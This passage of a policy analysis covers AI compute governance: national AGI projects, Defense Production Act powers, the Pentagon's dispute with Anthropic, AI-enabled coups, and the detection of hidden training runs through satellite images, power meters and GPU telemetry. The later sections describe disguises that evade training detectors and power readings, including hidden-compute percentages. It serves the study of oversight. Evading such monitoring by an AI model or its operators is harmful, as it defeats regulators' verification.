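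California's public colleges are also weighing commercial AI products against more independent systems. In November 2026 the University of California announced another deal with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT to students, while considering its own data centres. The state's community colleges have asked for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. They say it would cost a "fraction" of the price of commercial products.

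Public ownership doesn't guarantee fair access either. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer note that smaller institutions often lack the staff to prepare applications and manage grants. A public cluster would need to set aside time and technical help for them, or much of the new capacity would probably go to the universities that already get the most.

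## The case for state direction of private clusters

A government that wants to use a frontier-scale cluster could take control of clusters that companies already own, either entirely or for certain purposes, instead of building one. People who favour this think that AI will soon matter too much to national security for company executives to make the final decisions about it. Most of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them. Anyone who thinks both are decades away has much less reason to want state direction.

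Depending on the proposal, control would go to the US government, a group of countries, or the companies themselves under government orders.

### A single national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have an AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, suggests that AI developers, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with the developers merging more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government needs to nationalise the companies, and compares their future role to that of Boeing, which builds aircraft for the Pentagon under contract.

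Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under the first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. Michael Kuiken, a commission member, told Axios (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and said the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also been carried out through contracts.

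The best reason for a national project is protection against theft. A spy who copies a trained model's files gets the result of a training run without needing a cluster, and can ignore the developer's safety precautions. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can keep out a major intelligence service that makes the files its top target. He thinks adequate security would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified information, and physical protection of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns of sabotage, and says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers, though outsiders can't easily check that claim.

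The argument is convincing about the need for government help with security, but less so about pooling the clusters. The government could set security rules for each company and guard its sites, as it does for contractors that handle military secrets. Pooling would leave fewer places to defend, but a single theft could then expose everything the country had developed.

Little of Aschenbrenner's political forecast had come true by 21 May 2026. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentator's review of his predictions, developers had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the forecast could still prove right.

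### An international laboratory

Plans for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund and govern together. Some would create a shared research centre alongside the companies, much like a very large public cluster. Stricter plans would move the most powerful training runs into the joint laboratory and ban them elsewhere. Only these would direct private clusters, because member states would have to stop their own companies from using their clusters for such runs.

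Such a laboratory could end the race between developers. A company that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests, so each company has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to go slower. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for a national project, which could "spend some of our lead" on safety. But an American project would stop the race only among American companies, while a laboratory that included China could also slow the race between countries.

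That would require the United States and China to trust each other with the results, and to detect secret training runs outside the laboratory. Aschenbrenner proposes a more limited arrangement, in which a group of democracies would develop superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other. The group would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. This would be easier to negotiate than a laboratory that included China, but the race would continue because the democracies would be trying to win it.

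### State control with private owners

A government could also let companies keep their clusters but require permission for the largest training runs, order a pause when tests raise concerns, or claim computing time in an emergency. The argument for these powers is democratic authority. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the US nuclear arsenal. He argues that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, elected governments should control it, as they control armies.

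Partial control would apply that principle without asking officials to run a laboratory, which matters because even Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. For months in 1941, the responsible American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

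But government control isn't automatically democratic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, not the Pentagon or a company. A law passed after public debate would have more democratic authority than an order from a defence secretary, even if both gave the government the same power over a cluster.

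### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that a US national project could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known at the time. The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and Berg and Ho neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

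They assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, which matches the share of US economic output that Apollo cost in its peak year, about 0.8%. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% in its peak year, or about $122 billion today. A fifth of the spending would go on costs other than hardware. Chip performance per dollar would start at the H100's level and improve by 30% a year. A 100-day training run at 40% utilisation would then reach 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP, using an 8-bit number format that is twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one.

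As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that most American chips would go to the project. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say would perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the utilisation and number format from the first calculation, though, that many H100s would perform about 1.8×10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is therefore consistent with their assumptions, but 3×10²⁹ looks too optimistic.

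Clusters and spending in 2025 and 2026 provide a test of these assumptions.

| | Berg and Ho's project | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $122–244 billion | $413 billion in capital spending by four companies in 2025 |
| Chips | 27 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million in the whole world at the end of 2025 |
| Power | 7.4 GW | about 21 GW for the same chips at Colossus 2's rate |
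| Training run of 100 days | 2×10²⁹ FLOP | about 8×10²⁷ FLOP on all of Colossus 2 |

The chip estimate looks reasonable, since the world already had about three-quarters of that number two years before the deadline. The budget now looks small, because annual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion by 2026, according to Epoch AI, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. A national project would therefore add less money than Berg and Ho's comparison with Apollo suggests, and its main advantage would be the power to bring chips together.

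The power estimate seems much too low. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW for 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 790 watts each, while Berg and Ho's total works out to only 274 watts each, including cooling. They assumed that efficiency would improve by 40% a year, which is plausible. But they also multiplied the power by the 40% utilisation, as if a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic used only 40% of its electricity. Chips waiting for data still draw a good deal of power. To fit within 7.4 GW, the project's chips would have to be about three times as efficient as those in Colossus 2.

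This changes their conclusion that chips would run short before power did. They thought a single site could get enough electricity from the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027, but at 21 GW the site would need more than twice that capacity and almost four times New York City's average consumption. The project could divide the chips among several sites, but training one model across them would be much harder.

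Berg and Ho also estimate that pooling existing chips, without speeding up construction, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. At the end of 2025 the five leading developers together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone, so pooling their chips would have given somewhat less than they estimate. A larger increase would have required taking chips from cloud customers, advertising systems and other businesses.

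Even if the government found the chips and the electricity, the project could be delayed because developers usually need a series of smaller experiments before a much larger run, and more money can shorten that work only so far. A war over Taiwan could also delay the project by cutting off the supply of TSMC's chips, and such a war might be the reason the project began.

### What American law can compel

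The US government already has some legal power over private clusters. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Berg and Ho expect a national project to use the act to get power equipment quickly, but it might also apply to the chips themselves.

**Priority orders.** The president can require a company to fulfil a government contract before any other. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services. If an agency placed a priority order for 50,000 chips, a cloud company would have to fill that order before serving its commercial customers. The agency would still have to pay, because the rules normally let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would cost about $5.8 billion.

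The act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want. Rozenshtein explains that lawyers disagree about whether this power covers products a company doesn't already make. By default, companies can reject orders for "a service not performed". A cloud provider could hardly use that exception, since renting out chips is its business. A company that kept all its chips for its own models would have a better case for refusing.

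The broadest power is allocation, which lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. That wording seems to include data centres, and could cover a company that doesn't rent out its computers. During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. It has barely used the power since, and Rozenshtein notes that courts are often sceptical when an agency claims vast powers from an ambiguous law.

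Taking computing time would still be easier to defend in court than forcing a developer to retrain a model. An order to retrain looks like an order for a new product, and it might violate the developer's freedom of speech if courts decide that choices about training are a form of expression. Computing time is an existing product, and a company that ran the government's own program would not have to change or endorse anything.

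Another part of the DPA lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it to make developers report on large training runs. Officials can use this power to learn what a cluster is doing, but not to get computing time on it.

| Legal power | What it can compel | Could it reach computing time? |
|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | Government work goes first | Yes, from companies that rent out chips |
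| DPA compelled contract | Accepting an unwanted contract | Probably, if the company already rents out chips |
| DPA allocation | Distributing services and facilities as the president directs | Apparently, but almost untested |
| DPA information demand | Answering questions | No |
| Export controls | Getting a licence before selling to foreigners | It can deny time to others, not obtain it |
| Procurement conditions | Accepting terms or losing federal business | Only from companies that want the business |

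Export controls can stop an American company from sending chips or technology to a foreign customer, and the government can attach conditions to a licence. For example, it could approve chips for a data centre abroad only if the owner agreed to inspections. But a company that trains models in Texas on its own chips isn't exporting them, and a licence rule can't make the company run a job for the government.

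The federal government could secure computing time from Microsoft or Amazon, which sell to many agencies, by making it a condition of procurement. But like partnership contracts, such conditions don't bind a developer that wants no federal business.

Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that the latest extension of the Defense Production Act ran through September. In October the administration said it would use the act to spend $150 million on fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*), which suggests the act was still in force. That spending was a subsidy, so it is little help in predicting how a court would treat an order for chips.

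### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two cases in 2026 tested how much pressure the US government could put on an AI company. Both concerned models, not clusters.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 that prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On 24 February Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of that Friday. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to use the DPA or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as essential to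 national defence and the other as a danger to it.

By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the supply-chain label, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March under a law specific to defence procurement and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The decision barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for the department.

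Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under the defence procurement law was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The vote was 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

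The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions and a potential military operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms of use. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. It held that FASCSA doesn't require a supplier to have hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

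Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a court filing, warning that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

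The designation gave the Pentagon a way to exclude Anthropic, but it did not make the company drop its restrictions. Pressure may have worked better on its competitors. By the time Hegseth made his threats, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

The dispute could have affected Anthropic's access to clusters indirectly, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are defence contractors. Rozenshtein said on a Lawfare podcast that if the government banned its contractors from all business with Anthropic, the company would lose its computing capacity, "effectively a death sentence". The restrictions Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe are narrower and concern contractors' use of Anthropic's products in government work. Anthropic was able to rent more capacity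 from CoreWeave and SpaceX that spring.

The appeals court's reasoning could still matter to cluster owners. The court treated Anthropic's ability to change its software as a security risk, even without any sign of bad intent. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would also count as a risk if it said it would cut off an agency that didn't pay its bills. If so, the Pentagon could use the threat of designation in negotiations over computing time.

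In the second case, in June 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model for 18 or 19 days, depending on the account. The directive had a faster effect than the Pentagon's months of pressure, but stopping a company from offering a model is simpler than making it work for the government. Neither case settles whether officials could take over a private cluster against its owner's wishes.

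### Abuse of power by a single controller

A government that controlled the largest clusters could use them against its own citizens or political opponents. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have traditionally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a leader who controlled them would need far fewer people. The danger would be greatest if a small group had sole access to the most capable systems, because nobody else could match them. A single national project could give a small group that access.

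Aschenbrenner replies that private control is worse. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that company boards are a poor safeguard, while the state has courts, a constitution and generals who can refuse illegal orders. He also wants Congress involved, since Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the original Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

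He replies that a company head could stage a coup without employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. But the same would apply to a president whose AI systems had replaced soldiers and civil servants. A general's right to refuse an order is little protection if the order goes to an AI system instead. Courts may also act slowly. By the end of August, almost six months after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, the two courts that had ruled disagreed about whether he had punished the company for its speech.

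The danger is a reason to divide control. Davidson and his co-authors favour giving several institutions access to powerful AI so that each can check the others. Partial control fits this approach better than a merged national project, as long as the agency that can stop a training run can't also use the cluster for its own purposes.

### The reaction of rival countries

A national project might also provoke the countries it aims to outpace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would respond if the United States were building a system that could give it lasting military dominance. China could speed up its own work, steal the results or sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", because each side could expect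 the other to disable a project that came close to dominance.

Kuiken answers that China may advance faster than American intelligence agencies expect, so holding back would be risky too. He told Axios that he would prefer the US government to have AGI first. His argument is strongest if China would race at full speed whatever the United States did. If an openly declared American project would make China race harder, the project could bring about the threat it was meant to prevent.

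Private clusters may also provoke rivals, since China can't be sure that a company's model won't reach the Pentagon. A national project would remove that doubt, but it could be easier to attack. Satellites would almost certainly spot a 21 GW site, and disabling it could stop the entire project, whereas an attack on Colossus 2 would leave New Carlisle and Abilene running. Spreading the chips over many sites would reduce this risk but give up much of the advantage of pooling them.

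## What a cluster reveals about the training done on it

Satellites that could detect a national project already detect many company clusters. But a regulator checking a company's reports, or an official deciding whether to halt a training run, also has to know what the chips are doing. A cluster's location and size show only the most training it could have done. To find out what training took place, a government needs evidence from closer to the chips, and most of that evidence depends on the owner's cooperation.

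### What outsiders can see

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of a great deal of heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the power available to the computing hardware follows:

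IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in the building's permit works out to about 212 MW.

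When Epoch could compare the model's results with another figure, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The method is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

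Permits for backup generators provide a separate check on a site's power demand. Diesel generators pollute the air, so owners normally need a permit that states how many they will install and how powerful each one is. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, although this is less true of the largest sites. Epoch's six sources for the Stargate site in Abilene gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

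Epoch's map still misses a little over half of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 21–70%. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so other analysts would find it hard to repeat all of Epoch's work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has its own model of data centres but sells it privately.

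An electric utility has better information about a site's power use than any satellite. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW around the clock. The utility would notice a customer of that size but couldn't distinguish it from other large users by its load alone. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kW, which isn't distinctive. Traffic between a site and the internet is also weak evidence, because a training run only occasionally needs to download data or upload a copy of the model.

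Even a perfect analysis of a building can leave Epoch unsure who rents the chips and how many they rent, because cloud companies and developers often keep the arrangements for a particular site secret.

### What chip sales add

Sales figures include chips in buildings that nobody has found, so they are a useful check on the map, but they also have gaps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates assigns chips to a few large companies and puts the rest under "Other", without a full breakdown. The figures also don't show who uses the chips.

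Chip sales data can give, at best, an upper limit on how much training the whole world could do. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could complete about 2,500 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast only 81 models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, so the limit is almost no use for estimating how many runs took place.

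### What a cluster's capacity can rule out

The limit is more useful for a single cluster. Suppose a company has 200,000 H100s, about as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025. At 40% utilisation they perform 7.9×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That is enough for about 25 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Biden's executive order required a report, or for a single run 25 times as large. The company could also use the chips to serve users all year and complete no training runs.

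| How the owner uses 200,000 H100s for a year | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training only, 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 50 |
| Training only, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 25 |
| Training only, 16-bit arithmetic, 20% utilisation | 12 |
| Half for R&D, with a tenth of that for final training runs, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation | 1 |
| Serving users only | 0 |

A cautious regulator would start from the first row. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The calculation also assumes that the network lets all the chips work on one job. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, reports that some owners build clusters without the network that the most demanding AI work needs.

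Capacity is most useful for ruling out small sites. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s could perform at most 5×10²⁵ FLOP, even with 8-bit arithmetic. A government looking for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore ignore such a site, unless it was working with others.

Large clusters have usually been capable of far more training than companies are known to have done. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the leading company machines had ten times the performance that the largest known runs needed. Pilz and colleagues calculated each run's needs by dividing its total FLOP by its length and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. An observer who assumed that each company used its whole machine for one run would have overestimated the largest runs roughly tenfold.

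The comparison leaves out experiments before the final run, and it can't include runs that nobody outside the company knew about. There is also no clear sign that the gap is closing. The performance needed for the largest runs grew by a factor of 3.4 a year and the machines' performance grew by a factor of 3.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Where the rest of the computing goes

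Much of the remaining capacity goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate.

Epoch AI separated final runs from everything else by estimating the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or described between April 2024 and March 2025, then comparing these costs with press reports of OpenAI's total spending on computing. Trial runs that prepared for a final run count as experiments. The split is therefore rough, and Epoch AI describes similar spending figures as "quite uncertain". But final runs would make up most of the R&D spending only if the estimate for them were several times too low.

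Inference took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and R&D took the other half. If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used only 5% of the total. A company that divided the computing of 200,000 H100s in the same way would complete about one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

Growth in a developer's stock of chips can mislead observers about how much compute its next model will take to train. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

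### What a provider's records add

A compute provider can narrow down what its chips are used for, because its bills show whether a large block of them went to OpenAI or to a bank. But the bill is the same whether 50,000 chips spend three months training a model or answering requests.

Network records can help distinguish training from inference. Chips exchange gradients during training, which gives the traffic a regular pattern, while inference servers mostly handle separate requests that arrive at irregular times. The pattern is more informative than the amount of traffic, because a large model also runs on several chips when it answers a single request, and those chips exchange data too.

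Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that proposals for catching customers who split a training run between providers assume each provider can tell what its own chips are doing. If a customer can pass training off as something else, adding up the providers' records won't reveal the run.

### Telling training from inference

Workload classification tries to infer what kind of job a chip is running from physical signs such as its power use, without looking at the code or data. It relies on two differences between training and inference. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because the chips also calculate corrections to the parameters, which they apply at the end of each step. Chips that train together also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls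 together.

Rahman and Tajdari used counters built into the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) use measurements from a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that measures a whole site's power use.

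| Study | Data | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs at once | 98.2% of readings classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of recorded intervals detected |
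| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute periods of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters inside the GPU once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded ordinary training, disguised training, inference and non-AI jobs such as physics simulations. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It also worked well on types of GPU missing from its training data. Detection was worst when the researchers designed a disguise with full knowledge of the classifier and tested it against a version that hadn't been trained on that disguise.

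A classifier with 98% accuracy can still produce many false alarms. This one mislabeled about 3% of the non-training readings as training. If 10 servers out of 1,000 were training, it would flag nearly all 10, along with about 30 others. Repeated readings would remove random errors, but the classifier would still flag a legitimate job that always resembled training.

Training on several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one. The classifier labelled at least 99.6% of the multi-GPU readings correctly, even when Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise the training. They attribute the difference partly to traffic between GPUs, but none of their nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier must have picked up the effects of that traffic indirectly. Results from eight GPUs are also limited evidence about a cluster of 100,000.

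A cloud company could use these counters to monitor its customers, because it controls the machines. They are much less useful to a government when Google trains on its own chips, since Google's software would report the readings. The government would need chips that protect the counters from tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) examines other signs of activity for cases where an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the server. Delays in a chip's calculations and memory revealed patterns of use, but they are better evidence of how busy a chip is than of what it is working on.

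A probe on the power cable can detect training without depending on the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp tested 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 non-AI workloads. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief drop in power use when the chip updates the parameters, a step limited by how fast it can move data in and out of memory. The probe took ten million readings a second, but accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, which suggests that cheaper equipment would work. Disguising the training cut its speed by 28–69%. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines and would probably have to monitor them continuously.

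Kimpson's method first records the work that the owner has declared, then flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of disguised training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same basic idea, in which an operator could show that a machine's activity matched an approved pattern, such as running a particular Llama model on 128 H100s. How narrowly to define each pattern is an open question, because a broad definition could let unapproved work through, while a narrow one would set off an alarm whenever the owner made a harmless change.

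In Kimpson's test, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. But the test used one chip and a model of only 168 million parameters. If 200,000 chips each had their own monitor, and each monitor gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 23,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

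The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor flagged an idle chip as suspicious 99.97% of the time. Inspectors would soon notice these false alarms. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because it can make the monitor miss training.

One meter on the main power supply would be far simpler to install than probes on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular rise and fall in power that training causes. This rhythm drifts as parts of the cluster slow down, so they used a tracking method also used in sonar. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

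In the simulation, the most effective disguise kept 13% of runs hidden for a full day. The researchers also trained a small language model using this disguise, and it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that also held for frontier models, hiding a run would be very expensive.

The simulated runs repeat their cycle about once a second, and the method searches only for rhythms near that speed. Llama 3's main set-up took about six seconds for each update, so the method might have missed it unless shorter cycles within each update were visible. Some inference jobs can also be mistaken for training because they have a similarly regular rhythm. Batteries that smooth a site's power demand for the grid could hide the rhythm of a real run, but an inspector could solve this by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips.

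### How much computation a power reading can hide

Even if an inspector knows that a cluster is training a model, a law based on FLOP requires an estimate of the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine whether electricity use can provide one. Their starting point is a simple relationship:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

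An electricity meter measures only total energy use. Energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can influence. The same total can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

The researchers measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed. In the worst case, the theoretical limit was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. This limit exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use a faster format. The researchers also found a way of scheduling work that hid at least 41%.

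More information from the operator makes the limit on hidden work much lower. It falls to 5.9% if inspectors can repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions. If the same percentage applied to 200,000 H100s, it would still leave room for 3.7×10²⁶ FLOP of hidden work a year, enough for three training runs above the level in Biden's order. A power meter is therefore more useful for checking a developer's account of its work than as a substitute for that account.

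### What the developer's own logs add

The developer's records are the only evidence that directly identifies the model. The log of a training run can include the number of parameters, the data, the number of tokens and the progress after each update. The usual rule of thumb then gives the FLOP without any guess about utilisation. But the developer can leave out a run or describe it incorrectly.

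Outside evidence makes such omissions harder. A declared run has to be consistent with the number of chips, the hours the provider billed and the electricity used. If the declared jobs account for only half of a busy cluster's chip-hours, inspectors can ask about the rest. They could also rerun a short part of the training from a saved copy of the model and compare the results.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining several such sources, including inspections, suppliers' records and cameras in data centres. It also borrows from nuclear inspections the practice of comparing a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

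Access to logs and code could expose trade secrets and, for government work, military secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting inspectors see the code and data of a model answering harmless questions and record the chips' activity. If the same model later produced the same pattern of activity while working on sensitive data, they would accept the match without seeing that data.

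### When one cluster doesn't match one run

All these methods are easiest to use when a single cluster trains a single model, but Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly train one model across several sites, because it is difficult to get enough electricity at one. If two sites split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each would do only 5×10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would therefore have to add up the chips available to each developer across all locations. For Anthropic, that would mean combining records from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX.

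Spreading a training run across sites can also create new evidence. One full set of gradients for the largest version of Llama 3 takes up 810 gigabytes. If two sites exchanged a full set after every six-second update, each would have to send more than a terabit per second. The company operating the link would probably notice such steady traffic, but satellite images wouldn't show it. Training methods that exchange less data would make the traffic harder to notice.

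Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it mixes inference with training. The model produces many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, even though it is part of training. A developer can do this on separate chips, so a classifier might correctly label those chips "inference" but fail to identify that they are being used for a training run.

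Synthetic data has the same effect. The chips that generate it are doing inference, but Epoch counts the cost as research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. None of the three experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning as a separate type of training, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. A law with a compute threshold would have to state whether the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

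### A trial on a working cluster

The experiments on real hardware used at most eight GPUs at a time, and a meter for a whole site was tested only in simulation. Kimpson and colleagues would like to repeat that test with real multi-GPU training, but they don't yet have the equipment. They also couldn't check their simulation against power measurements from entire data centres, because companies treat those as confidential.

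A trial on a working commercial cluster could show how much a government can learn. An independent team would run a secret schedule of known jobs on part of the cluster for several weeks, while the owner recorded everything else. The schedule would include ordinary training, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, inference, idle periods and a run shared with another site. One group of analysts would see only the site's power meter readings. A second group would also get billing records and data from the chips' counters. Both groups would have to submit their conclusions before seeing the schedule.

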